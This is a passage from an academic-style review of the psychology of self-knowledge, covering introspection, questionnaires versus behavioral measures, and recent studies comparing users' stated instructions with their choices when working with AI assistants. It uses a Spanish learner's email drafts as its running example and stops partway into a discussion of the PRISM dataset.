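In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, Adam Morris (2025) thinks people could know more about themselves than they usually report. He starts from an experiment in which people counted passes in a basketball video. Many of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk across the court, though anyone looking for the gorilla sees it easily. Morris proposes that people likewise miss some events in their own minds because they aren't attending to them. For example, someone estimating how common homicide is may go by how easily examples come to mind, perhaps without noticing that she is doing this. Morris thinks she could notice it if she paid attention, but he doesn't expect attention to reveal low-level processes, such as how her memory finds the examples.

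Most of his evidence comes from therapists and meditation teachers. Aaron Beck, the founder of cognitive therapy, wrote that his patients were "only dimly aware" of some of their thoughts until he directed their attention to them. Patients and meditators often say they have become more aware of what goes on in their minds. But these reports themselves rely on introspection, so they can't show that introspection has become more accurate.

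Morris also describes some more objective findings:

- When researchers asked people to attend to their spontaneous reactions to social groups, people could report attitudes that matched their later scores on a test of implicit bias.
- After feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy in a visual task, people judged their own accuracy better, both in that task and in a memory task.
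- People whom trained interviewers had guided through a detailed account of their experience were less prone to choice blindness.

Morris calls the evidence "suggestive at best". The training may have taught people to make better inferences about themselves without giving them any new access to their own minds. Young (2024), in *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?*, also complicates the comparison with the gorilla by reporting new evidence that people have some awareness of objects they fail to notice. Morris allows for this by saying that unattended mental events may be faint or quickly forgotten, not wholly unconscious. That would fit the swap experiments, in which some people who said nothing about the swap could later pick out the swapped pictures.

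His hypothesis mainly concerns the processes behind judgments and choices, so it applies more directly to causal reports than to goals. But he includes goals among the things people can attend to. If he is right, the reliability of a stated goal depends on how much attention the person has given it. The learner has had months to notice whether she still cares about Spanish. Someone who types "make this better" between two meetings may not have considered whether he wants the text to be shorter, more polite or more persuasive, and could give a better answer if the assistant asked.

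Prompting people to look inward probably wouldn't be enough, however. Morris warns that people who are asked to introspect tend to slide into justifications and general theories about themselves. Interviewers can spend half an hour helping someone describe a single moment, which is longer than people would tolerate for help with an email. An assistant could still borrow their method of asking about a particular occasion. "Were you happy to send yesterday's email as it was?" gives the learner something definite to recall, so it is less likely to draw out a theory than "What do you really want from me?"

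### Making up one's mind

Bem, Carruthers and Morris all treat a goal as something that already exists for the person to discover. The philosopher Richard Moran thinks this leaves out the most important way in which people know their own minds. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, a summary of his book on self-knowledge, Moran (2004) says a question about oneself can be theoretical or deliberative. A person answers a theoretical question, such as "What was I about to do?", by finding something out, and a deliberative one, such as "What am I going to do now?", by deciding.

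Beliefs work in a similar way. If someone asks the learner whether she thinks it will rain, she considers the clouds rather than her own mind. Moran calls such an answer an avowal. The person states her attitude by considering the reasons for it, without needing evidence about herself. When the learner avows her goal, she considers whether writing Spanish is worth the trouble, and in concluding that it is, she commits herself to trying.

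This explains how her stated goal could have authority even if her past behavior doesn't fit it. A diner who has ordered steak on ten visits asks for fish on the eleventh. The waiter had good grounds to predict steak, but if he brings it, he has got the order wrong. The ten steaks show what the diner wanted on ten other evenings. Likewise, the eight accepted drafts show what the learner did before today, and they cannot override a decision she makes now. An observer may correctly predict that she will abandon her goal, but what she should aim at is still up to her.

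Moran (2004) adds in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* that people have this authority only to the extent that they actually determine their attitudes through their reasons, an ability he calls "partial, fragile, and imperfect". A person with a phobia may judge that spiders are harmless and still be terrified of them. The learner can decide to write her own emails but not to enjoy it, so her avowal is better evidence of what she will try than of what she will enjoy.

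### People who never follow through

The hard case for Moran is someone who repeatedly avows a goal but never pursues it. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who sincerely resolves to quit and then feels drawn back to the tables. The gambler would be evading responsibility if he treated his resolution as a mere prediction and abandoned it because his record makes success unlikely, but he would be fooling himself if he ignored that record.

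A man who has announced every January for ten years that he will learn Spanish, but has never opened a book, may form a real intention each time and lose it by February. In that case, his statement is true when he makes it, and he needs help keeping to it. Or he may never have formed the intention. When asked whether he wants to learn Spanish, he considers whether it is worth learning and says yes, as most people would. His answer shows the assistant what he approves of, but he forms no intention as a result, so by Moran's own condition the answer has no special authority as a statement of what he intends.

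His actions can help distinguish these possibilities. A gambler who gives his bank card to his sister is acting on his resolution, even if he later breaks it. The man with the January ambition might pay for a class, or ask the assistant to hide its drafts until Friday. If he has never taken even an easy step, and turns down every offer of one, it is hard to believe that his announcements settle anything. Two weeks of accepted drafts are much weaker evidence, especially if the assistant never offered the learner anything else. In both cases, the assistant uses behavior to judge whether the person has made a decision, and does not need to infer a rival goal.

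The record can also help the person decide. Moran accepts that people sometimes need to look at themselves as an outsider would. For example, someone asked to take on a demanding task may remember letting people down before and wonder whether she can be trusted with it. Corbi (2007) argues that much of what Moran describes as moving between a theoretical and a deliberative attitude takes place within deliberation itself. That seems right for the learner. If the assistant shows her the eight drafts, she may use that evidence about herself to choose a goal she can keep, such as writing only the opening sentence of each email for now.

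### When a false explanation is useful

If people partly make up their minds by talking about themselves, a mistaken explanation of their choices may have some value. Bortolotti argues that confabulation has benefits as well as drawbacks. Someone who explains her choices, even wrongly, can see herself as a competent person who acts for reasons. Psychologists have found that people who see themselves this way persist longer with their goals and often do better at them. Bortolotti also cites a study of graduates looking for jobs, in which those who played down inconsistencies in their preferences were more likely to get desirable offers.

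An explanation also gives other people something to question. In one of Bortolotti's examples, a company director hires Tim over Arya because of a bias she is unaware of, and says Tim was more experienced. Her colleagues can compare the two CVs and point out that he wasn't. If she had said she chose at random, they would have had less to discuss. Bortolotti accepts that a true explanation would give a better understanding of the choice, but doubts that it would support the person's confidence in herself as much as the false one does, and the true explanation often isn't available to her.

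The learner's remark that she took a draft because she was short of time could work this way. If she believes that she normally writes her own emails and that yesterday was an exception, she may write the next one to live up to that belief. But she could also use the same excuse every time, since most work emails have some kind of deadline. The research Bortolotti cites covers confidence and consistency in general and doesn't compare people who confabulate with similar people who don't. It therefore gives the assistant a reason to leave some doubtful explanations uncorrected, but not a good reason to believe them. The assistant can let yesterday's excuse pass and ask whether she has time to write today's email herself.

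### Observations that would separate the accounts

An experiment could test some of these differences directly. Researchers would recruit several hundred people who say they want to learn to write a language, and randomly give half of them full drafts by default and the other half outlines. After a month, they would ask each person about their goals and ask observers who had seen that person's record what the person wanted.

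| Account | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Bem: inference from behavior | People given drafts more often say they only want the emails sent, mainly if their goal was weak to begin with |
| Carruthers: interpretation | People and observers make similar errors, and observers do nearly as well as the people themselves once they also have a record of their inner speech |
| Morris: attention | Attention training that never mentions languages makes people's reports more accurate, and helps observers less |
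| Moran: decision | "What are you going to do?" changes what people do next more than "What do you seem to want, judging by last month?" |

The Moran row is an extrapolation, because Moran offers a philosophical account of what an avowal is and does not predict behavior. The accounts are partly compatible, since people could infer their minor preferences from what they do and still decide on their larger goals.

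Reminding people of their original goals just before the final question would be a further test. According to Greenwald (1975), self-perception theory and dissonance theory make opposite predictions about such reminders. Self-perception theory holds that people infer their attitudes from behavior, so a reminder gives them a clearer internal cue and they should change less. Dissonance theory holds that people are trying to escape an uncomfortable conflict, so a reminder makes the conflict more obvious and they should change more. Greenwald doubted that such experiments could decide between the theories, because supporters of either could adjust it to fit the results.

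Murphy's objection to Carruthers points to a more basic difficulty. If people who received drafts say they no longer care about learning, the drafts may have misled them about their goal or changed it, and the researchers can't tell which from the answers alone. They could follow up by giving both groups a month of free choice between drafts and outlines, with neither preselected. If those who had said they only wanted their emails sent went back to writing for themselves, the drafts had probably distorted their reports. If they kept choosing drafts and were still content with that when shown their original goal, they had more likely changed their minds.

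## Questionnaires and behavioral measures compared

Researchers can compare what people say with what they do without settling how people know their own minds. They give the same people questionnaires and behavioral tasks, then see which scores are more stable over several months and which better predict how those people live. The questionnaires usually do better on both counts, so behavior is not always the better evidence. It is much better evidence, though, of how much of something a person does.

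Most of this research covers dispositions, such as willingness to take risks, rather than goals. It is still relevant because the argument for discounting stated goals depends on the assumption that observing people is a more reliable way to learn about them than asking them.

### How noise limits a correlation

Researchers usually express test–retest reliability, the agreement between two rounds of the same measure, as a correlation. At 1, everyone keeps the same place relative to everyone else, and at 0, the first round of scores is useless for predicting the second. In the simplest model, each score has a stable part, which differs between people, and random noise, which differs between occasions. Reliability is the stable share of the variation:

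reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance of the noise)

Suppose language students differ in how much they want to practice, with a variance of 4. A questionnaire adds noise with a variance of 1, so its reliability is 4/5, or 0.80. Watching what each student does with a single exercise adds noise with a variance of 12, because one student is tired that day and another happens to like the topic. Its reliability is 4/16, or 0.25. The formula used earlier for choices among homes then limits the expected correlation between the two to:

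√(0.80 × 0.25) ≈ 0.45

Most of the noise is in the behavior, so observing more exercises would help. If the noise in each exercise is independent, averaging 12 exercises reduces the noise variance to 1 and raises the limit to 0.80.

Scores can also change because people do, so a low figure over a long interval does not always mean a poor measure.

### Taking risks

*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) is the most thorough comparison of this kind for a single disposition. In Basel and Berlin, 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 each spent a day completing 39 measures of risk-taking. Twenty-two were questionnaire measures, with items such as whether a person generally takes risks or tries to avoid them. Nine were behavioral tasks, such as pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst, and most of these paid real money.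 For the other eight, people reported how often they smoked, gambled or did other risky things. Six months later, 109 of the participants completed all the measures again.

| Measure | Test–retest reliability | Average correlation with others of the same kind | Average correlation with reported risky activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Behavioral tasks | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
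| Reported risky activities | 0.65 | 0.18 | – |

The questionnaires gave more repeatable results than the tasks, but so few people were retested that the true gap could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.39. The questionnaires also correlated more strongly with the risks people said they took in real life, though the correlation was small (0.13).

Questionnaires and tasks correlated at only 0.06. Given their average reliabilities, measurement noise would still allow a correlation of up to √(0.68 × 0.46) ≈ 0.56, so noise cannot be the main reason for the gap. When Frey and colleagues corrected each correlation for unreliability, the correlations rose but the gap remained. The two kinds of measure seem to capture largely different things.

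The behavioral tasks were also barely correlated with one another. People who took more risk pumping the balloon were hardly more likely than others to choose the risky lottery. This makes it hard to infer a person's preferences from her behavior, since the answer depends on which behavior the researcher measures.

The questionnaires' agreement could reflect a shared bias. A man who likes to think of himself as daring may give daring answers to every questionnaire, and give them again six months later. As evidence against this, Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of impulsivity in which self-reports correlated about 0.5 with the reports of people who knew the person, while behavioral tasks correlated about 0.1. What the person says about himself may have shaped his acquaintances' opinions, but they have also seen how he behaves.

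### Self-control

Measures of self-control show a similar pattern. For *A large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures* (Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2017), 150 people completed 37 tasks and 23 questionnaires twice, on average 115 days apart. *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues, 2019) reports an average reliability of 0.80 for the questionnaires and 0.45 for the tasks. Reliability varied widely among the tasks, and some, such as those measuring how much people discount later rewards, were much more reliable than average.

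Eisenberg and colleagues then used the full sample of 522 people to test which scores predicted outcomes such as drinking, smoking, obesity, mental health and income. They made each prediction for people whose data they had not used to fit the model. The questionnaires explained 10% of the variation on average, and between 3% and 29% depending on the outcome. The tasks explained 1% on average and never more than 6%. Adding the tasks to the questionnaires made a noticeable difference only for income and related milestones.

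Noise does not explain this failure. The researchers combined the many task scores into five broader ones, which were highly repeatable but still predicted very little. How someone performs in a few minutes of laboratory tasks may have little to do with whether they smoke.

But the outcomes were self-reported too, which gives questionnaires an unfair advantage. As Eisenberg and colleagues point out, a person may reason that she drinks heavily and must therefore be impulsive. Her impulsivity score then predicts her drinking only because she based it on her drinking. This is the kind of inference Bem described, and it would make the questionnaire an indirect report of behavior.

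*Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* reports that, among students in low-income French schools, questionnaires predicted behavioral and school outcomes better than a behavioral task did. The best predictions came from questionnaires filled in by teachers rather than by the students themselves, although researchers had considered teacher questionnaires the worse method. Teachers watch a child for months, so the result supports long observation in ordinary life as much as it supports questionnaires.

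### Why words and tasks disagree

Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, give two reasons. One is that the behavioral tasks are unreliable, partly because psychologists designed many of them for a different purpose. In the Stroop task, people name the color in which a word is printed, and nearly everyone slows down when the word "green" appears in red. The task works very well in experiments because the effect shows up in almost any group. But if everyone slows down by about the same amount, scores vary little between people, and most of that variation is noise.

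Their other reason is that the two kinds of measure capture different things. A task records how someone handles an unusual, tightly controlled situation, often while trying as hard as she can, whereas a questionnaire records how she says she usually behaves across many ordinary situations. Dang and colleagues cite research in which people with manipulative or callous personalities did as well as others on reliable tests of empathy but described themselves as much less empathetic. If both results are right, these people can tell what others feel but are not inclined to care, and a researcher who wanted to know how they treat their friends would be better off with the questionnaire.

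More recent work supports the second reason more than the first. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. Using a model that separates random error from real change over time, they found an average reliability of 0.61 for questionnaires, 0.60 for reports of how often people did risky things, and 0.25 for behavioral tasks. Correlations between different kinds of measure were around 0.1 or lower.

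Reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed, much less than whether two measures were of the same kind (7.5%) or covered the same area of life, such as health or investing (11.2%). This suggests that unreliability isn't the main reason measures disagree. The test may understate the role of noise, because nearly all the tasks were unreliable and the analysis could have attributed some of the effect to the kind of measure. But the average reliabilities would still allow a correlation of √(0.61 × 0.25) ≈ 0.39, well above what the researchers found.

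Self-reports also vary in reliability. In the same data, reports of smoking had a reliability of 0.91, while reports of ethically risky behavior had 0.18, lower than that of the average task.

The wording of the question also matters. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, surveyed 760 people about how often they took various everyday risks. People's general attitude to risk predicted this frequency on its own, but it added little once the researchers included impulsivity, thrill-seeking, and attitudes to health and social risks specifically. The survey relied entirely on self-reports, so it cannot show whether people described their behavior correctly. It does suggest that specific questions are more informative than broad ones. An assistant should therefore learn more by asking "Do you want to write your work emails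 in Spanish yourself?" than by asking "Do you enjoy learning?"

### From laboratory tasks to an assistant's records

An assistant's log has an advantage over these tasks because it covers real emails with real consequences, and may cover hundreds of them. Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer questionnaires by recalling episodes from their lives. If so, questionnaires may do better than tasks because they summarize far more behavior, and a long log might do the same. The studies of risk and self-control are therefore good evidence against judging a person from a few choices in an artificial setting, but weaker evidence against judging her from a year of ordinary choices.

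But a long log averages out only random noise. If the assistant shows the Spanish learner a finished draft every time, seeing it affects every entry in the same way. A hundred acceptances would very reliably measure what she does when a draft is in front of her, but the assistant would learn no more about her other preferences from them than it did from the first eight.

Behavior can also help track one person from hour to hour. Dang and colleagues describe a study in which momentary changes in a person's performance on an impulse-control task predicted whether they would snack in the next hour, but differences in performance between people did not. Similarly, a run of quickly accepted drafts may show that the learner is in a hurry this afternoon, even if it reveals nothing about her aims for the year.

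### How much people do

People are poor at estimating how often or how long they do things. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 106 results from studies that both asked people about their media use and logged it. The reports correlated only moderately with the logs and were rarely accurate. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of estimates of screen time came within 5% of the logged figure. That is a poor result, even though the test is strict. Someone who used her phone for three hours would have to be right to within nine minutes.

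An assistant can't correct people's estimates of their screen time by adding or subtracting a standard amount. Similar proportions of studies have found overestimates and underestimates, according to *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students*. The 319 students in *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* reported an average of 146 minutes a day on social media, while the logs showed 102. The 495 adolescents whose phones were tracked in *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* underestimated their use, reporting 1.44 hours for the past year, compared with 1.64 hours logged.

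When the researchers asked the adolescents again after the tracking period, their average estimate was 1.63 hours, almost exactly right. But an accurate average can hide large individual errors if some people guess too high and others too low. Asking about a recent period does not always help. *Systematic comparative validation of self-report measures of sedentary time* compared 21 ways of asking people how long they sit with readings from a posture sensor. The correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.36, and people did no better when recalling the previous day than the previous week.

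If the learner says she takes a draft "now and then" and the log shows she takes eight in ten, the assistant should rely on the log. Logs are good for counting, while she has to estimate from a few emails she happens to remember. The log may still be incomplete, because she could be writing other emails on her phone without the assistant. Even an accurate count doesn't show whether she is happy with how often she takes drafts.

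Parry and colleagues also found that questionnaires about *problematic* media use matched the logs even less closely. This is weaker evidence against the questionnaires than it seems, because they partly measure distress and loss of control, and someone who spends five hours a day on her phone for work may have neither.

These errors weaken the case for questionnaires in research on risk and self-control. The reports of risky activities in Frey and colleagues' study were consistent over time, but people can make the same underestimate again six months later. The outcomes that Eisenberg and colleagues predicted may contain similar errors.

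### What other people see better

Friends judge some of a person's traits better than the person does. In 2010, the psychologist Simine Vazire published a model of when this happens. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* explains that Vazire started from an older four-box grid, which sorts traits by whether they are known to only the person, only others, both, or neither. Her model predicts which box a trait will fall into based on how visible it is and how much it affects the person's self-image.

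A trait's visibility matters because friends can judge only by outward signs. They can hear how much a woman talks at dinner, but she knows better than they do how anxious she was. Self-image matters because people have a motive to misjudge their own flattering or embarrassing traits. Most people would like to be intelligent, so a friend may judge their intelligence with less bias than they can. People should therefore judge themselves more accurately than their friends do on traits that are hard to see and carry little prestige, and less accurately on visible traits that people prize.

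Some evidence supports both parts of the model. In the first study of *Personality Comparison between Lethal and Non-lethal Intimate Partner Violence Perpetrators*, interviewers judged extraversion more accurately than psychoticism, which is harder to observe. On self-image, *People have modest, not good, insight into their face recognition ability* cites a synthesis of meta-analyses by Zell and Krizan, in which people's ratings of their own abilities correlated only 0.29 on average with their performance. People often lack good information about how they compare with others, so vanity may not fully explain the weak correlation.

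Studies of particular abilities fit the model less well. *Believing in one's abilities* reports that others often judged a person's verbal intelligence more accurately than the person did, while numerical intelligence and creativity were often clear to both. But people knew more about their own skill in dealing with people than others did. Because that skill is visible and flattering to have, we would expect from the model that others would know more.

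Recordings can offer a more objective standard for visible habits. *This Examined Life* (Tenney, Vazire and Mehl, 2013) compared people's beliefs about how they typically behave with unobtrusive audio recordings of their daily lives. People with more accurate beliefs also had better relationships, according to those who knew them, so self-knowledge varies between people in ways that others may notice. However, recordings would be a much worse standard for what people want.

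Vazire's model gives reasons both to trust and to doubt the learner's account of her wish to write Spanish. The wish is mostly invisible to others, which favors her own account. But people admire those who learn languages, which gives her a motive to overstate it. An assistant should be a little more cautious about "I want to learn" than about "I just want this sent", because few people would say the second to impress others.

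### Present feelings and future plans

Researchers usually judge other measures of present feelings against the person's own report. Doctors ask patients to rate their pain because they have no instrument that measures it independently. They may doubt a particular patient's rating, but normally because of other things the patient said or did.

Bodily measures are not an easy alternative to questionnaires. *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response* exposed people to heights in virtual reality and found no correlation between the fear they reported and their physical responses. It also cites a study in which walking along a dimly lit path raised people's heart rate by 17% but did not make them report more fear of crime. They may have been afraid without realizing it, or they may have been more alert because they were watching where they put their feet. Heart rate alone cannot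 show which, and researchers treat it as a sign of fear largely because it often rises when people say they are afraid.

Psychologists have also tried to infer attitudes from how quickly people sort words or pictures. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Self-report measures outperform implicit tools in assessing thoughts and feelings*, reports that Olivier Corneille and Bertram Gawronski consider self-reports superior to these implicit measures. They gave this view in a perspective article, not a new experiment. Dang and colleagues similarly call one well-known test of racial bias a poor measure of differences between people.

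Test–retest reliability is the wrong way to judge a questionnaire about feelings. If a learner is uneasy about a draft on Monday and content with one on Thursday, her answers should differ.

When she has not yet acted on a plan, there is no behavior to compare with her report. If she says that she will start writing her own emails in March, the assistant cannot conclude from its January log that she has no such plan. The log can only help predict whether she will carry it out. Bagaïni and colleagues mention the gap between what people intend and what they do as one possible reason why attitudes to risk match behavior so poorly.

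Whether a questionnaire or a behavioral measure is the better source therefore depends on the question. A stated goal is most like a future plan, but people are also somewhat tempted to flatter themselves when they state one, as they are when they describe a trait they prize.

| Kind of question | Better source | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of past behavior | A log, if it is complete | Parry and colleagues |
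| Cause of a choice | An experiment that varies the suspected cause, or the person if she was weighing clearly labeled options | Nisbett and Wilson for hidden causes, Morris and colleagues for labeled options |
| Present feeling | The person | Corneille and Gawronski's argument, reported by Kara-Yakoubian |
| General disposition | A questionnaire rather than a few laboratory tasks | Frey and colleagues; Enkavi and colleagues; Eisenberg and colleagues |
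| Future plan | The person for what she intends, her record for whether she will do it | No direct comparison, because the behavior does not exist yet |
| Socially prized trait | A performance test, or people who know her well if the trait is visible | Zell and Krizan's synthesis for tests, *Believing in one's abilities* for verbal intelligence |

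## Studies of what users tell AI assistants and what they choose

Three studies from 2026 compare what people tell an AI system with what they choose. In one, people wrote instructions for an AI agent that would pick lotteries for them. In another, they chose which emails they would like an AI to draft. The third used a collection of chatbot conversations in which people had said what they wanted from an AI and then rated its answers. Each found some gap between words and choices, but the researchers explained it differently. One team thought people had trouble putting their preferences into words, another thought people did not know their preferences, and the third thought the size of the gap depended on how researchers measured the preferences people had named.

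What the assistant should do depends on which explanation is right. If the Spanish learner doesn't know what kind of help she likes, the assistant won't learn much by asking her. If she knows but can't describe it, the assistant should show her examples. If the assistant has misunderstood her words, it should find out what she meant.

### Instructions for choosing lotteries

The economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang made the most direct comparison, in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. Their analysis covers 267 American adults, who did the following:

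1. They chose between two lotteries 13 times.
2. With those choices still in view, they wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them.
3. They decided whether the agent should receive their past choices or their instructions.
4. They made 13 more choices between similar pairs of lotteries.

People could earn money from the agent's decisions, so they had a reason to write good instructions. Ellis and Huang then had the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 predict each person's second set of choices. They scored each agent by the prediction standard, which is the share of those later choices it got right.

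| What the agent knew about the person | Later choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

Claude made good use of the choices. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, scored 75%.

Compared with having no information, past choices gave an improvement of nine percentage points and written instructions gave six, so the instructions were about two thirds as useful. The three-point difference is less than half a choice out of 13. The design also favored past choices, because seven of the 13 new pairs were versions of earlier ones, with slightly different amounts or ten times the stakes. Instructions might do better when an agent faces an unfamiliar kind of decision, but the experiment didn't test this.

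Still, an agent that saw only two choices did as well as one with the written instructions, provided the two came from the harder pairs of lotteries. Two choices between lotteries with an obvious winner were less useful, since nearly everyone picks the same one.

### Failing to know and failing to articulate

Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggled to put their preferences into words. Their main evidence is the 73% for Claude's instructions, which shows that words can convey nearly all the useful information in the choices. Claude wrote an average of 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people. It used the words "expected" and "value" far more often, while people tended to write about the "highest" payment or the "chance" of winning.

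But this doesn't show that people knew their preferences and lacked the words. Claude wrote its instructions from the choices, as an outside observer would. A person who didn't know how she chose between lotteries would also write worse instructions than a skilled observer, and they can be just as short and vague as those of someone who knew but couldn't explain.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, is a clearer example of failing to put into words what one knows. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with it, the overall results were similar, and it too predicted better from people's choices than from their instructions. But when it wrote instructions based on those choices, an agent using them scored only 71%, no better than with people's own instructions. With Claude's instructions, GPT-5.4 scored 74%. It had all the information it needed but failed to get some of it into the instructions,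 which could also happen to a person who knows what she wants.

Researchers could separate the two problems in people with a recognition test like the one Reilly and Doherty gave their students. They would show each person several descriptions of how someone chooses between lotteries, one based on her own choices. If she picked out her own description after failing to write a good one, she knew her preferences but couldn't describe them. If she couldn't pick it out, she may not have known them.

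Another of Ellis and Huang's results fits both explanations. Some people's choices violated expected utility theory, the standard economic account in which a person weights the value of each outcome by its probability. For people with no violations, instructions and choices worked about equally well. Each additional violation lowered the accuracy of the instructions by 4.1 points and that of the choices by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more violations have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. For example, someone might pay extra to be certain of winning but take the riskier option when both are unlikely to win. She would have to describe both habits, and she might not have noticed them.

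Some preferences are hard to articulate even with a great deal of help. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million judgments of texts, including editors' decisions, prizes and readers' votes. They used AI to search for criteria that could predict these judgments, then compared the criteria with a model trained directly on the texts. The criteria captured at least 85% of the preferences in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but only 61–85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. The study deliberately covers the shared tastes of groups and leaves out individual taste. Still, a user asking for a short story is unlikely to describe what she wants more fully than a systematic search would, so an assistant should expect to need examples more for fiction than for code.

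### Who is better served by words?

In the lottery experiment, past choices predicted better than instructions for 46% of people, instructions predicted better for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. Chance could produce almost the same split, so it is little evidence that some people communicate better in words and others through choices.

The two agents disagreed on 25% of the choices, or roughly three per person. The agent with past choices led by three percentage points overall, so it must have been right in about 56% of those disagreements. If that figure were the same for everyone and the disagreements fell at random, past choices would come out ahead over 13 choices for about 47% of people, instructions would for 31%, and the two would tie for 22%. The results for people with many violations of expected utility theory suggest some real differences between people, but an assistant could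 not reliably tell from a single set of 13 choices whether a person's past choices or instructions were the better source.

The same problem affects the test of whether people knew which agent served them better. Excluding ties, 56% of people picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. If one or two lucky predictions often decide which agent is more accurate, even someone with excellent self-knowledge would find it hard to pick the right one.

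People's estimates of the difference in performance are better evidence of poor judgment. Those who chose to give the agent instructions expected it to do better with them than with their past choices, but on average it did worse. Those who chose to give it their past choices were right on average that it would do better with these, but they greatly overestimated how much better. So an assistant shouldn't rely on users to tell it whether their words or their behavior will better predict their choices.

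Ellis and Huang also gave an agent both sources and looked at cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the written instructions in 67% of these conflicts, and GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. The economists relate this difference to the companies' training, saying that Anthropic's explicitly prioritizes users' stated goals, while OpenAI's use of human feedback doesn't do so in the same way. They did not test this explanation, and the descriptions of training they cite date from 2022.

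Claude leaned toward the source that predicted people's choices slightly less accurately. But people usually write instructions because they want someone to follow them. If a client tells her broker never to risk her savings and he gambles with them because she has gambled before, he may have predicted her next choice correctly, but he has still disobeyed her. People in the lottery experiment were not asked which choices they would stand by when their instructions and behavior conflicted.

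### Which emails people want help with

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) draw the strongest conclusion against asking users in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*. They argue that relying on users' introspection "actively misleads" designers, and that an assistant should learn when to offer drafts by observing how people use it rather than by having them fill in settings.

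Fifty people who regularly handle email at work imagined that they were project managers at a large technology company. GPT-5 wrote 16 email scenarios, which the researchers then checked. The scenarios covered every combination of four features: whether the email was urgent, whether answering took much effort, whether the sender was important, and whether the request was routine. Each participant saw 15 pairs of emails and chose the one in each pair that they would rather have AI help them draft a reply to, making 750 comparisons in all. Participants then ranked the four features by importance.

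On average, people ranked urgency first and effort second. In their choices, effort mattered most and urgency made no difference. Lai and colleagues turned the rankings and the choices into simple scoring rules and checked how many of the 750 comparisons each rule got right:

| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or new | Comparisons right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
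| People's rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| People's choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

Out of 750 comparisons, the behavioral rule led the stated rule by 27, and the stated rule trailed equal weights by only nine.

Lai and colleagues describe these figures as predictions, but they derived the behavioral weights from all 750 comparisons and describe no separate set for testing the rules. The 61.3% therefore meets the explanation standard, since it measures how well the weights fit choices people had already made. The study tested its machine-learning models more strictly, on comparisons left out of the fitting. A logistic regression, which learns one weight for each feature, predicted 58.0% correctly, almost the same as the stated rule. The best of the four models predicted 60.5%. In this study, then, behavior may predict choices up to about three points better than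 the stated rule, or almost no better, depending on the method.

Urgency and effort had nearly the same average rank, 2.06 and 2.18. If three of the 50 people had put effort first and urgency second instead of the reverse, the averages would have been equal. The stated rule turns the small difference in rank into weights of 40% and 30%. People who were comfortable with AI ranked effort very slightly ahead of urgency, at 2.05 against 2.08.

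The behavioral result is also less certain than it might seem from the 750 comparisons, because the correlations are based on only 16 emails. Lai and colleagues first estimated how strongly people preferred each email, then correlated that with the four features. The correlation was about 0.60 for effort and zero for urgency, but the 95% confidence intervals are very wide, roughly 0.14 to 0.84 for effort and −0.5 to 0.5 for urgency. Details of particular emails may also have affected the result. In one urgent email, a colleague needs a presentation sent again before a meeting, and an AI-written reply would be little use for that.

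The two questions also differed. When people compared emails, they chose the one they wanted AI help with, but they ranked the features by what makes an email "worth drafting", with no mention of AI. The Spanish learner might say that an urgent reply to her boss is the email most worth drafting, and still prefer to use the assistant for a long, tedious report. Someone who treated the two questions as the same could mistake this difference for poor self-knowledge.

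As further evidence, Lai and colleagues report that people gave urgency as a reason 20% of the time right after a choice, but 66% mentioned it in the final survey. They suggest that people were rebuilding their reasons from memory and choosing ones that sounded professional. But people gave about one reason after each choice and nearly three in the survey, so most reasons would come up more often there. As a share of all reasons given, urgency rose only from about 20% to 23%.

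Effort probably affects when people want help, and some people may underestimate how much. An assistant could sensibly offer a draft when a reply looks laborious, as well as when it is due soon. But these results are too weak to justify ignoring users' settings, and they concern the weights people report, not their goals. A rule that predicts 61% of choices about imaginary work emails is no reason to doubt a user who says, "Don't draft anything to my family."

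### Priorities and ratings in PRISM

The third study examines how much an apparent gap depends on the measurements. It uses data from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 1,500 people on how important it was that an AI system be factual, safe, creative, and so on. They then talked to several of 21 language models, rated up to four answers to each opening message, and said how much the same attributes had mattered in picking the best answer. These reasons correlated only weakly with the priorities they had reported in the survey.

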